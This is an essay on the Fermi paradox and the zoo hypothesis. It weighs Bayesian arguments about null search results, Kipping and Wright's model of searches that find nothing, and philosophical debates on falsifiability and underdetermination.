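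In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence counts as evidence only when we would strongly expect to find something. Scientists who study Earth's deep past often argue from missing evidence, although they typically had no strong expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks they are justified because such arguments give them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. This describes the Fermi paradox's role in astronomy well, since Hart's argument from absence prompted others to model how a frontier spreads and how long settlements last. But it gives us a reason to investigate the silence, not to believe that nobody is there. The law of likelihood also doesn't require a strong expectation, since it treats absence as weak evidence when we only weakly expected to find something.

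### Adding "and they hide"

The hypothesis that civilisations exist and hide can never be more probable than the hypothesis that they exist, because every possible Galaxy with hidden civilisations also has civilisations, and in some possible Galaxies civilisations exist but none hide. Adding a detail to a hypothesis can lower its prior but never raise it, though the detail can make the hypothesis fit the evidence better.

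In the example, the two concealment hypotheses have a combined prior of 0.20, against 0.50 for visible civilisations. Visible civilisations therefore start out 2.5 times as probable, but silence is ten times as probable under concealment. Given silence, concealment is four times as probable as visible civilisations, at 0.36 against 0.09. Concealment comes out ahead because its prior was more than a tenth of the prior for visible civilisations.

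A more sceptical person might give concealment a prior of 0.005 and visible civilisations 0.695, with the empty Galaxy still at 0.30. After the silence, the empty Galaxy would have a probability of about 0.80, visible civilisations 0.19 and concealment 0.013. Silence nearly triples the probability of concealment but leaves it just above 1%. No hypothesis could have gained by a larger factor, because the likelihood of silence is already 1, the maximum, under both concealment and the empty Galaxy.

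People who propose concealment seldom state its prior, perhaps because it is easy to start from the silence and look for an explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) object in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that hypotheses such as deliberate concealment or universal self-destruction are entertained "not out of independent scientific plausibility" but because they could explain what we observe. If they are right, we risk counting the silence twice. Someone who gives the zoo hypothesis a prior of 0.15 because the silence needs explaining, and then multiplies by the likelihood of silence, has used the same observation to set the prior and to update it. The prior has to come from somewhere else, such as what we know about how civilisations behave or how hard it is to hide.

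The likelihood of 1 also needs defending. It requires uniformity of motive, meaning that all civilisations able to reveal themselves choose not to. Sandberg and colleagues note that any such mechanism must be extremely reliable. If each of 100 civilisations independently has a 0.99 probability of staying hidden, the probability that all of them do is only 0.37. If there were 4,500 travelling civilisations, as in Crawford's optimistic estimate, each one's probability of revealing itself could be no more than about 1 in 6,500 for silence to have an even chance.

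This arithmetic no longer applies if the first civilisation imposes its rules on all the others, because then only one policy can fail. But that is a further assumption, which lowers the prior again.

### If the concealment leaks

Now let the zoo leak. Suppose that if it exists, each new survey has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The probability that it survives one survey is 0.95, and the probability that it survives twenty is

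$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If the Galaxy were empty, all twenty surveys would certainly find nothing, so 0.36 is also the Bayes factor for the zoo hypothesis against the empty Galaxy. The odds of zoo to empty fall from 0.50 to 0.18. Another 25 null surveys would bring the factor below a tenth and the odds below 0.05. These null results would not refute the zoo hypothesis, but they would be a good deal of evidence against it.

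Null results also begin to separate the concealment hypotheses from each other, because they favour the hypothesis whose civilisations hide better. If civilisations that hide out of fear are still perfectly hidden, the odds of the zoo hypothesis against the fear hypothesis fall from 3:1 to almost even.

Null surveys can weaken the zoo hypothesis only up to a point. Suppose that its prior of 0.15 consists of 0.10 for a leaky zoo and 0.05 for a perfect one. After twenty null surveys, the leaky version has lost nearly two thirds of its weight relative to the empty Galaxy, while the perfect version has lost none. The combined odds of zoo to empty fall from 0.50 to 0.29, and further null surveys can never push them below 0.17. The perfect zoo's share of the total zoo probability rises from a third to well over half. A defender who responds to every null result by saying that the keepers must be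 more careful than we thought is therefore updating correctly, as long as they don't treat the perfect zoo as though it had started with the whole 0.15.

The calculation also depends on the surveys being independent. Twenty searches for radio beacons at similar frequencies may all fail for the same reason, if the keepers are careful about radio but careless about something else. In the extreme case, where one survey's failure guarantees that all the others fail, twenty null results provide no more evidence than one, and the Bayes factor stays at 0.95. Searching in different ways helps because a single precaution is then less likely to defeat every search.

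### Kipping and Wright's model of null results

Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, built a more general model than the example of twenty surveys with a known 5 per cent chance each. They intended it for searches for anything from fossils on Mars to flying saucers. A search examines a number of targets, such as stars, and labels each one a detection or a null. An unknown fraction f of the targets have what the search is looking for. Where it is present, the search finds it with detection probability d, which Kipping and Wright call the true positive probability. The model also includes the chance that something else imitates the signal, which matters a great deal for interpreting a detection but cancels out when every result is null.

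The two hypotheses are that f is zero, so that none of the targets has the thing, and that f is somewhere above zero. If f is above zero, the probability of a null for one target is 1 − fd. Since nobody knows f, Kipping and Wright give every value between 0 and 1 the same prior weight and average over them. For N nulls in a row, their general formula then reduces to

$$K = \int_0^1 (1 - f d)^N \, df = \frac{1 - (1 - d)^{N+1}}{(N+1)\,d}$$

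K is the Bayes factor for "present in some targets" over "present in none", so a smaller K means stronger evidence of absence.

With a single null result, K is 1 − d/2. Even a perfect search, with d equal to 1, gives only one half, because the target may have been one of those without the thing. This happens half the time on average when every value of f is equally likely.

With N perfect nulls, K is 1/(N + 1). Kipping and Wright count a factor of 10 as "strong" evidence, so a perfect search needs nine nulls to reach it. The number rises steeply as the search gets worse:

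| Detection probability | K after 1 null | K after 20 nulls | Nulls needed for "strong" evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.048 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.095 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.63 | 199 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.91 | 999 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

Twenty nulls give a factor of 0.63 in the row for 0.05, compared with 0.36 for the leaky zoo, because the two models make different assumptions. The leaky zoo had a definite 5 per cent chance of exposure in every survey. In Kipping and Wright's model, a search succeeds only if the target also has something to find, and the fraction of such targets could be small. Twenty nulls are therefore more probable under their model and count less against it.

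Someone who starts with even odds needs nine nulls to reach posterior odds of 10 to 1 against existence. If the prior odds favour existence, the number needed is ten times those odds, minus one, which is 23 perfect nulls at the 0.70 to 0.30 of the worked example. Kipping and Wright call an experimenter who is already certain "dogmatic", since no finite run of nulls can outweigh infinite odds, and advise such people not to waste their time on experiments.

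The equal weighting of f matters even more. In Crawford's optimistic case, about one star in a hundred million has a civilisation now. If f is that small, a search of nine targets, or even nine thousand, would almost certainly find nothing. But when every value of f is equally likely, the prior probability that f is below one in a hundred million is only one in a hundred million. The evidence becomes "strong" after nine targets only because this prior almost rules out rare civilisations. Kipping and Wright also warn that conclusions about a sample apply to other targets only if the sample is representative.

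*The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (Kipping, 2026) later calculated how much the choice of prior changes the answer. The calculation assumes a perfect detector, so missed signals do not affect the result. With equal weight on every fraction, nine nulls are again enough for strong evidence. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight on fractions near 0 and near 1, requires 32. A third prior, which Kipping designed so that every possible number of detections is equally likely beforehand, requires 99.

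Kipping applies this to the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a proposed space telescope that might examine about 25 planets for signs of life. By his formulas, 25 perfect nulls would favour "no life in the sample" by a factor of 26 with equal weighting, about 9 with the Jeffreys prior and about 5 with the third prior. Three people who each claim that their prior is neutral could therefore disagree about whether the same survey had reached the threshold.

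With enough data, differences between priors usually stop mattering, but Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, doubt that this will happen here. They treated the silence as a long run of failures, one for each planet that could have produced a civilisation visible across the Universe, and asked whether finding primitive life elsewhere should make us more pessimistic about a civilisation like ours reaching that stage. It should if the chances of life, intelligence and later success are independent of one another. When they assumed instead that all three chances are equal, so that a high chance of life means a high chance of the other two, the same discovery was good news. They concluded that we have neither independent support for a prior nor enough data to make the choice of prior unimportant.

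Their model records only whether any civilisation becomes visible, so one that reaches an advanced stage and hides counts as a failure, just like one that dies out. We can infer from the silence that visible success is rare, but not which kind of failure is responsible.

### Searches that cannot succeed

The bottom row of the table, where the detection probability is zero, matters most for concealment. Such a search gives a null result whether or not anyone is there, so K is always 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Kipping and Wright call such experiments "impotent".

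A telescope search can be uninformative even when nobody is hiding. *Information Gain as a Tool for Assessing Biosignature Missions* (2023) considers a mission that looks for objects of a certain size with an instrument too coarse to make them out. The mission will find nothing whether or not the objects exist, so a null result doesn't change the probability that they do. Engineers can recognise and correct this fault because they know the instrument's resolution and the hypothesised size of the objects. But if the targets are actively hiding, a better instrument may not help, because they might respond by hiding better.

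Kipping and Wright use the term "unbounded avoidance capacity" for the problem that a null result can always be made consistent with aliens who are sufficiently elusive or advanced. They start with a mild example, a survey of Mars that finds no living organisms. Life could still exist deep below the surface, where nobody looked, but Martian microbes aren't trying to avoid anyone, and drilling deeper would test the idea. With an intelligent and far more capable target, we don't know how far the avoidance would go. If it has no limit, the probability of detecting the aliens goes to zero, and the search cannot test whether they exist.

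Kipping and Wright argue that even if nobody hides perfectly, we can't legitimately assume a small chance of detecting hidden aliens, such as 1 per cent. The chance depends, they say, on how evasive the aliens are, which nobody can know before finding any. Any figure is therefore conditional on assumptions about the aliens' abilities, their behaviour and what they look like.

The 5 per cent in the leaky zoo is such a figure. The calculation correctly shows what twenty null surveys imply about a zoo that leaks at 5 per cent, but nobody has proposed a zoo with that rate. People leave the rate open, so the result doesn't carry over to the hypothesis they propose.

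Kipping and Wright recommend searching for things that no known natural or human process can produce, such as a signal of a particular kind above a particular strength, rather than for aliens. The detection probability is then a property of the instrument, and astronomers can measure it by adding artificial signals to their data and counting how many they recover. Kipping and Wright acknowledge that the experiment then no longer addresses aliens directly. A null result shows that such signals are uncommon among the targets, but a hidden civilisation would not be sending any.

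### Whether bounds would do

We may not need an exact detection probability. If we could show that each survey had at least some minimum chance of detecting a hidden civilisation, every null result would reduce the odds of the zoo hypothesis by at least a known factor. With a minimum of 5 per cent per independent survey, 45 nulls would bring the Bayes factor of zoo to empty below a tenth. With a minimum of 1 per cent it would take 230, and with 0.1 per cent about 2,300. A modern survey can cover many more stars than that, but each star would count as a separate survey only if the results were independent, and the same precautions might protect every star.

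An upper limit is much less useful. Suppose we know only that the leak is no more than 5 per cent. If we spread our belief evenly from zero to 5 per cent, the average is the same integral as in Kipping and Wright's model, and twenty nulls give a factor of 0.63. But an even spread makes a leak of less than one in a million extremely unlikely. If we instead give equal weight to each factor of ten between one in a million and 5 per cent, which seems at least as reasonable when we don't know the leak's scale, the same twenty nulls give about 0.93. And if we think there is some chance that the leak is exactly zero, the factor can never fall below that chance, as with the perfect part of the zoo.

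Kipping found a similar sensitivity in a related problem, the rate at which unknown natural processes imitate signs of life. If that rate could be anything up to 100 per cent, even an unbroken run of detections would need to cover 12,366 planets to give strong evidence of life. Capping the rate at 90 per cent reduces the number to 14, but a cap of 99.9 per cent gives 461 and a cap of 99.99 per cent gives 2,165. Kipping finds it hard to imagine how anyone could argue for one of the last two caps over the other. The figures don't apply to the zoo hypothesis, because the caps are on imitation rather than missed signals, but any bound used there would also need a good reason behind it.

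What we can conclude also depends on how we model our doubt about each null result. In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) asked what future planet surveys could conclude if every result were negative. With perfect observations, about 40 nulls would show with 99.9 per cent confidence that fewer than a fifth of such planets have the feature being sought, and about 80 would lower the limit to a tenth. They then allowed for two kinds of doubt.

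Two kinds of doubt can affect a survey that finds nothing. The first is whether each planet belonged in the sample. If half were of the wrong type, astronomers can compensate by observing twice as many. The second is whether the survey missed a feature that was there. Angerhausen and colleagues treated this doubt pessimistically, counting a 20 per cent doubt as though a fifth of the null results were missed detections. Their best estimate of how common the feature is can then never fall below 20 per cent, however many planets they add. Even a 5 per cent doubt of this kind weakened the survey's result more than a 50 per cent doubt about the sample.

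Concealment casts doubt on the null results themselves, and more observations don't remove that doubt. The floor depends partly on the pessimistic assumption that a fifth of the null results conceal a civilisation, and nobody has shown that any of them do. But anyone who believes the zoo hypothesis makes that assumption, so they can't expect a longer list of quiet stars to settle the matter.

A useful minimum would have to come from something the hiders cannot control. Building on proposals Alexey Arkhipov made in the 1990s, Crawford suggests space debris as one candidate. Any civilisation that works in space produces some, and starlight eventually pushes the smallest specks out of the civilisation's planetary system. Over billions of years, some would drift into ours and settle in the lunar soil. Zookeepers could keep their ships away from Earth and switch off their transmitters, but they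 may be unable to stop micron-sized grains of alloy that others shed long before the hiding began.

This answers part of Kipping and Wright's objection, because the minimum would depend on physics and the amount of industry rather than on how evasive anyone is. It would still require estimates of how much debris a spacefaring civilisation sheds, how much survives the journey and how reliably a laboratory could recognise a grain as artificial. It would also apply only to hypotheses in which the hiders live in our physical universe and cannot remove everyone else's debris. That excludes the planetarium hypothesis, in which the builders would decide what we find in the lunar soil.

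## Whether hidden civilisations are an unfalsifiable hypothesis

Critics often call concealment hypotheses unfalsifiable. Strictly, a hypothesis is falsifiable if it excludes some possible observation, so that making that observation would refute it. But people use "unfalsifiable" for at least four different complaints:

1. Nothing could refute the hypothesis.
2. Nothing could confirm it.
3. The data we have now fit a rival hypothesis equally well.
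4. All the data we could ever collect would fit a rival equally well.

One of these complaints can apply to a hypothesis when the others don't. A single white raven would refute "all ravens are black", but no number of black ravens could prove it, because the next one might be white. The evidence in a murder case may fit two suspects equally well until the laboratory matches the fingerprints to one of them.

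### What the zoo hypothesis rules out

Ball wrote in *The Zoo Hypothesis* that the hypothesis "is falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable by future observations". It predicts that we shall never find the zookeepers, so finding them would refute it, but continuing to find nothing would not confirm it, because there might be nobody to find.

Ball's hypothesis is falsifiable by the philosopher Karl Popper's standard, because it conflicts with any discovery of the keepers. Popper proposed to separate science from everything else by requiring a scientific theory to conflict with at least one possible observation. Nobody needs to have made that observation, and nobody ever will if the theory is true.

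The perfect zoo hypothesis is falsifiable only in a weak sense. It combines two claims, that other civilisations exist and that we shall never detect them, and only the second is falsifiable. Popper pointed out that no observation can contradict a bare claim of existence, such as "there is a white raven somewhere", because the raven may be somewhere we haven't looked. We shall also never detect anyone if the Galaxy is empty, so any discovery that refuted the perfect zoo would refute the empty Galaxy too.

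By the same standard, "all ravens are black, and an undetectable goblin lives under Paris" is falsifiable, because a white raven would refute it. The comparison is slightly unfair to Ball, since his civilisations explain why we detect nothing, whereas the goblin has nothing to do with ravens. But an empty Galaxy would explain the silence too. If the Galaxy is empty, the zoo hypothesis is false, but no search could ever show that it is. People who complain that nothing could refute the hypothesis are right in this sense, which is usually the one they have in mind.

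Ball's claim that we could never confirm the hypothesis is a little too strong. The keepers might one day announce themselves and explain that they had been hiding. This would confirm the hypothesis without contradicting its prediction that we shall never find them, since they would have initiated the contact. Only the keepers could provide this confirmation, because if we discovered them by our own efforts, they would have failed to hide.

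A stray transmission from a civilisation that was otherwise keeping quiet would be evidence for leaky concealment. A run of null results would count against the hypothesis but could never contradict it, because a search that has only some chance of success can fail by chance. Popper accepted that hypotheses about chances are not strictly falsifiable and that scientists have to agree beforehand how improbable a result must be to count as a refutation. If each survey had an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the hiders, the probability of a hundred surveys all failing would be only 0.6 per cent, and most scientists would reject the hypothesis well before then.

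So Popper's criterion, applied strictly, unhelpfully ranks total concealment above leaky concealment. Total concealment excludes more observations, but none that an empty Galaxy would allow. A search could help us decide only about leaky concealment, which excludes very little.

| Complaint | Total concealment | Leaky concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing could refute it | False, since any discovery of the hiders would, but true if nobody is there to discover | True of null results, which can only make it improbable; a civilisation that had plainly never hidden would refute it |
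| Nothing could confirm it | True, unless the hiders reveal themselves | False, since a search might catch them out |
| Present data fit an empty Galaxy equally well | True | Nearly true, if our searches had little chance of exposing anyone |
| All possible data would fit an empty Galaxy equally well | True for as long as the hiders choose | False |

The most serious objection is that the hypothesis of hidden civilisations fits all possible data. A perfect zoo and an empty Galaxy predict the same observations, so the Bayes factor between them is exactly 1, and no amount of searching can change it. How much this matters depends on whether it is justified to assume total concealment, and on how defenders of the hypothesis respond when evidence turns up.

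### "They let us find it"

If a spacecraft photographed an alien probe in the asteroid belt, Ball's prediction would have failed, but a defender of the zoo hypothesis might reply that the keepers allowed the discovery, perhaps to see how we would react.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in the early twentieth century why a reply like this is always available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem argued that we can never test a hypothesis on its own, because it yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions. If a prediction fails, we learn that something in the combination is wrong, but not what. To predict that we will never find the zookeepers, we must assume not only that they exist but also that they want to stay hidden, will continue to want to, and are good at it. If that prediction fails, a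 defender can still claim that zookeepers exist and give up one of the other assumptions.

Adding an assumption to save a theory is not always an evasion. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan does not exist, and nobody could explain Mercury's orbit until Einstein developed his general theory of relativity.

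Astronomers could test both rescues because each implied a place to look, and one of them failed. Popper's rule was to accept a rescue only if it makes the theory rule out more than before. Explaining a discovery by saying "the keepers allowed it" makes the zoo hypothesis rule out less, because it now fits both silence and discovery.

A defender could do better by stating in advance when the keepers would allow a discovery. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2011) mentions two thresholds that others have suggested: achieving light-speed travel, or starting a conversation with an intelligent probe nearby. If the keepers are waiting for light-speed travel, finding a probe in the asteroid belt today would refute the hypothesis. Continued silence long after we achieved such travel would also count heavily against it.

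The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. He wrote that we could keep any belief "come what may" if we changed enough of our other beliefs, if necessary by deciding that we had been hallucinating. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, objected that this shows only that people can keep any belief, and that nobody had shown that doing so would always be reasonable. Quine's defenders can answer that our standards of reasonableness are also beliefs that we might revise, but few people would want to revise them to save the zoo hypothesis.

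Laudan's distinction separates the hypothesis from its defenders. Someone who would explain away any discovery has made their own belief unfalsifiable, but the hypothesis that Ball published still excludes what it excluded in 1973. In a note that he last revised in 2004, Ball doubted that flying saucers had anything to do with extraterrestrials but, unlike such a defender, said what would prove him wrong: a piece of a saucer of extraterrestrial manufacture or, better, "a little green cadaver". Either would also have refuted the idea that the keepers are watching us inconspicuously.

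### The gardener and the dragon

In *Theology & Falsification* (1950), the philosopher Antony Flew described what happens to a claim when its defender keeps revising it to avoid refutation. He adapted a story by the philosopher John Wisdom, in which two explorers find flowers and weeds growing in a jungle clearing. One says that a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch, but no gardener appears. The believer suggests that the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electrified barbed-wire fence and patrol with bloodhounds. Nobody cries out, the wire never moves and the dogs never bark. The believer then says that the gardener is also intangible, scentless, silent and immune to electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from none at all.

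The believer began with a testable claim. Each qualification was small, but together they left nothing to check. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". He was writing about religious belief, and he ended by asking believers what would have to happen to persuade them that God did not love them, or did not exist.

Carl Sagan told a similar story in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), about a person who claims to have a fire-breathing dragon in the garage. When a visitor sees no dragon, the owner says it is invisible. The visitor proposes spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the owner says it floats. The owner also rules out an infrared sensor, because the fire is heatless, and spray paint, because the dragon has no body. Sagan argued that failing to disprove the dragon is no reason to believe in it. He also imagined footprints appearing in the flour and the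 paint revealing a crest, so the tests could have provided evidence of a dragon if the owner hadn't explained them away.

A defender of hidden civilisations can easily construct a similar sequence. Radio telescopes find nothing, so the civilisations must be avoiding radio. Infrared telescopes find no waste heat from giant structures, so they must be disguising it. Cameras find no probes on the Moon, so the probes must look like rocks. By the end, the hypothesis explains only why we haven't found the civilisations.

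In his original proposal, Ball said from the outset that the keepers had the technology to make sure we never found them, whereas the owner of the dragon added each new property after hearing about a test. Ball didn't need to retreat, because he started with undetectable beings, and the believer in the gardener only ended up with one. The parable better fits the broader belief that civilisations are common. Someone who held that belief in 1960, expected radio signals, and turned to the zoo hypothesis when none arrived has made the same kind of retreat as the believer in the gardener.

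Flew drew a stronger conclusion than Sagan, that a statement that denies nothing also asserts nothing. This goes too far for the zoo hypothesis, which denies that the Galaxy is empty. We may be unable to tell whether that is true, but the zookeepers, if they exist, know that it is. The philosopher John Watkins, who worked with Popper, called such claims "haunted-universe doctrines". *Confirmable and influential Metaphysics*, a philosophy forum post by Banno (2020), quotes a passage in which Watkins says that these doctrines are compatible with every finite set of observations but still assert something.

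### A testable zoo and an untestable one

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu accept that the zoo hypothesis could be true but want to keep most of it out of scientific discussion. They complain that researchers use the name for very different ideas, so they divide the hypothesis in two. Their untestable zoo hypothesis covers any deliberate attempt by an advanced civilisation to conceal itself. Such a civilisation is probably far ahead of us and could have almost unlimited ways to hide, so a believer can credit it with whatever keeps it out of sight. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu compare this to an "unknowable faith-based system" and call it a distraction.

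In their testable version, extraterrestrials may have sent robotic probes to the Solar System, as we might one day send probes to other stars. They aren't trying to hide the probes, but most of our surveys would have missed them because they would be only one to ten metres across and space is vast. With better cameras, we would either find a probe or become more confident that there are none. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu calculate how confident we can be about different parts of the Solar System.

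This makes the question much easier to study, but only by dropping the assumption that anyone is deliberately hiding. A probe that we have overlooked, but that nobody has tried to hide, fits the explanation that civilisations exist and we haven't found them. It is not evidence of a zoo in Ball's sense.

The division also has no place for civilisations that try to hide and sometimes fail. Whether we can test for them depends on how well they hide, but Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu would call them untestable because they hide on purpose. Even carefully camouflaged soldiers are sometimes found by their enemies. One reader of Nielsen's 2015 essay on the zoo hypothesis was hopeful for this reason, commenting that Murphy's law is probably universal. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu could fairly reply with Kipping and Wright's objection that nobody knows how often the hiders would slip up, so a test would still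 need a reason to think that they would leak some minimum amount of evidence.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu also cite calculations suggesting that no single authority could impose a zoo policy on the whole Galaxy. If the calculations are right, they make the zoo hypothesis less believable, even though it is supposed to be completely untestable. This is possible because a hypothesis that no telescope could test may still depend on assumptions about politics, physics or biology that we can examine in other ways.

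### Solipsist solutions

Ćirković places the zoo hypothesis in a wider class that he calls "solipsist" solutions. In philosophy, solipsism is the doctrine that only one's own mind is certain to exist. Ćirković uses the word more loosely, for proposals that extraterrestrials are or have been nearby and that their apparent absence has more to do with the limits of our observations than with the facts. In rough order from least to most viable, he lists:

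- extraterrestrial flying saucers
- special creation of Earth and humanity
- the zoo and interdict hypotheses
- directed panspermia, the proposal by Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel that someone deliberately seeded Earth with microbes
- the planetarium hypothesis
- the simulation hypothesis.

The simulation hypothesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published an argument for it in 2003. He noted that an advanced civilisation might have enough computing power to run many detailed simulations of its ancestors, including their conscious experiences. If many civilisations did so, simulated people would vastly outnumber the originals, and people like us should expect to be simulated. This conclusion does not follow if almost no civilisation reaches that stage, or if almost none that do are interested in running such simulations.

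Ćirković points out that Bostrom's simulation hypothesis would easily explain the Fermi paradox, though Bostrom was not trying to solve it. The programmers would have left out other civilisations, just as astronomers who simulate the inside of the Sun leave out other stars. The builders of a planetarium, by contrast, would be hiding other civilisations on purpose.

Bostrom's argument doesn't start from the silence, so he can't be accused of inventing the simulation to explain it, which is an advantage over the zoo hypothesis. But the programmers could have either left other civilisations out or included them, and a simulated Galaxy full of radio signals would fit his argument just as well. The silence therefore gives the simulation hypothesis little support, unless we have reason to think the programmers were saving computing power.

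Ćirković objects that most solipsist solutions are either untestable in principle or testable only over enormous distances and times. They also conflict with what he calls naive realism, the working assumption of nearly all science that there is a material world whose properties we usually perceive correctly. Supporters might say that the Fermi paradox is strange enough to justify giving up this assumption. He replies that we can explain the silence with less drastic assumptions.

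One way to explain the silence is to drop the assumption that Earth is typical, and suppose that complex life needs a very rare combination of conditions. Another is to drop the assumption that the Galaxy has always changed gradually. Bursts of gamma rays, for instance, might once have wiped out life over large regions, so that civilisations are only now beginning to appear. Either explanation could be wrong, but astronomers and biologists can look for evidence about both without doubting their observations.

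Ćirković therefore calls the solipsist solutions "a council of despair", to which we could turn if every other line of research failed. This is advice about the order of investigation. He adds that nobody should think the hypotheses improbable merely because they are desperate, and says that the simulation hypothesis might be quite probable on certain assumptions about the growth of computing power. Directed panspermia would also gain support if our own spacecraft accidentally carried life to another world, since we would then know that spacecraft can spread life.

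His advice seems right for an astronomer deciding how to spend the next ten years. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether hidden civilisations exist, because the explanations that are easiest to investigate are not necessarily the most likely.

### When two hypotheses fit the same data

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines what we should believe when it isn't enough to settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of buying apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If all I know is that you spent $10, I can tell that you didn't buy six oranges, but not whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. I could find out by counting the fruit in your bag, so the underdetermination is only temporary. It would be permanent if no possible evidence could settle the question.

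Bas van Fraassen's standard example of the permanent kind comes from Newton's physics. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws predict the same observations if the whole universe is drifting at a constant speed in one direction. The two versions are empirically equivalent, meaning they make the same predictions about everything we could ever observe.

One response is that physicists should leave the drift out, since Newton's theory works equally well with no claim about the speed of the universe. We could treat a perfect zoo the same way, by saying that we will never detect anyone and declining to say why. But this would be harder to accept, because we want to know whether we share the Galaxy with other civilisations, while the speed of the universe makes no difference to anyone in it.

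The comparison with Newton is also imperfect because the zoo and empty-Galaxy hypotheses differ over ordinary objects that are out of our reach, not over something that nobody anywhere could detect. Van Fraassen counted a thing as observable if we would see it in suitable circumstances, as an astronaut near Jupiter would see its moons. Zookeepers with ordinary bodies would be observable in this sense, because anyone standing next to one without its concealing equipment would see it. The two hypotheses are equivalent for us only because, under the zoo hypothesis, the zookeepers hide the evidence.

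The philosopher André Kukla argued that we can produce an empirically equivalent rival to any theory. One of his methods is to take a successful theory and suppose that powerful beings are manipulating our experience to make it look true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kyle Stanford replies that this is only Descartes' evil demon again. Descartes imagined an all-powerful deceiver to see which of his beliefs he could doubt. The demon threatens every belief equally, including your belief that you are reading, so it poses no special problem for scientific theories.

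The planetarium hypothesis comes close to Kukla's recipe. If its builders can fake the sky, they can also fake the age of the Earth and the orbit of Neptune, and we have no obvious reason to suspect them only when we are listening for radio signals. A zoo whose keepers merely stay out of sight is a much more modest hypothesis. It leaves nearly all of our astronomy intact, so we can't dismiss it as general scepticism. But it becomes more like the demon each time a defender explains another null result by giving the keepers another power.

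### The boundary of the observable

In 1991 Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that philosophers had been too quick to call theories empirically equivalent. The seminar outline *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020) sets out their three premises: what we can observe changes as instruments improve, theories need additional assumptions before they predict anything, and those assumptions change as we learn more, so a theory may gain new predictions. Any finding that two theories are equivalent is therefore provisional and relative to the science of its time.

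In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from its spectrum. The planetarium hypothesis has a similar history on a smaller scale. Baxter combined it with physical limits on information and energy, which gave the artificial universe a maximum size that people could start checking. Before that, a flawless artificial universe had seemed permanently indistinguishable from a real one.

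This reply seems to work for leaky concealment, because a better telescope may reveal what a worse one missed, as it does for planets or faint galaxies. It works less well for total concealment, because the hiders can adapt as our instruments improve and remain undetectable. If their concealment were perfect, the hypotheses would stay observationally equivalent forever, but we could only guess whether it was perfect.

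Some philosophers answer Laudan and Leplin by pointing out that a theory can face a new rival each time new data eliminate an old one. The zoo hypothesis could survive in this way for a very long time. If a survey refuted the version in which the keepers don't hide their waste heat, defenders of the hypothesis could move to a version in which the keepers hide that too. Each version would be testable, but testing them one at a time might never settle the argument.

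Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with identical predictions may not be equally well supported, because evidence can support a theory that does not predict it. The theory of continental drift, for example, implies both that regions of the Earth have had very different climates in the past and that the magnetism in old rocks should point in different directions from place to place. Finding this magnetism supports the theory, and through it the claim about climates, even though that claim does not predict the magnetism.

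A true prediction can also fail to support a theory. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin give the example of a study in Lynchburg, Virginia, which is supposed to show that reading scripture brings on puberty. The boys read scripture every day for years, and all of them had reached puberty by the age of sixteen. The theory predicts this result, but they would have reached puberty anyway.

The silence of the Galaxy is likewise poor evidence for a perfect zoo, since an empty Galaxy would also be silent. The continental drift example shows where better evidence might come from. The zoo hypothesis does not predict how easily life begins or whether distant civilisations could keep to a common policy, but learning about either could make the hypothesis more or less believable.

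Duhem's work also suggests caution about reaching the zoo hypothesis by elimination, as Crawford and Schulze-Makuch do when they narrow the solutions down to two. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true, but in physics there may always be a further possibility. Duhem asked whether light, if it wasn't a stream of particles or a wave, was "forbidden to be anything else at all". Modern physicists describe it as neither a simple particle nor a simple wave. Ball himself supplied a further possibility for the Fermi paradox. Ants in Manhattan may be unaware of people because they don't understand what it means when someone steps on them. Similarly, we may already be looking at the works of other civilisations without recognising them, in which case those civilisations wouldn't have to be hiding.

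### A sterile universe and a populous one

Nielsen (2025), in *The Rest is Silence*, applies Laudan and Leplin's argument to two extreme cases. In one, the universe contains no life beyond Earth, not even microbes. In the other, it is full of life and civilisations that we haven't found yet. Nielsen argues that the two are empirically equivalent at present because our instruments are too limited to detect any of the differences, although what we would eventually see in each case differs enormously.

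Nielsen then imagines that we explore and keep finding no life. Mars, Titan and the oceans under the ice of Europa and Enceladus all turn out to be lifeless. We search every remaining niche in the Solar System, then travel to another planetary system, chosen because it looks strange, and find only chemistry and geology. Even after centuries, these results would be consistent with what we know today. But he thinks the absence of life would at some point become so peculiar that we would start checking whether the laws of nature are the same elsewhere.

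We might also try to start life on other worlds. If every attempt failed for a different reason, we would suspect that something about Earth was unique. If some succeeded, we could check after a few billion years whether evolution had repeated itself.

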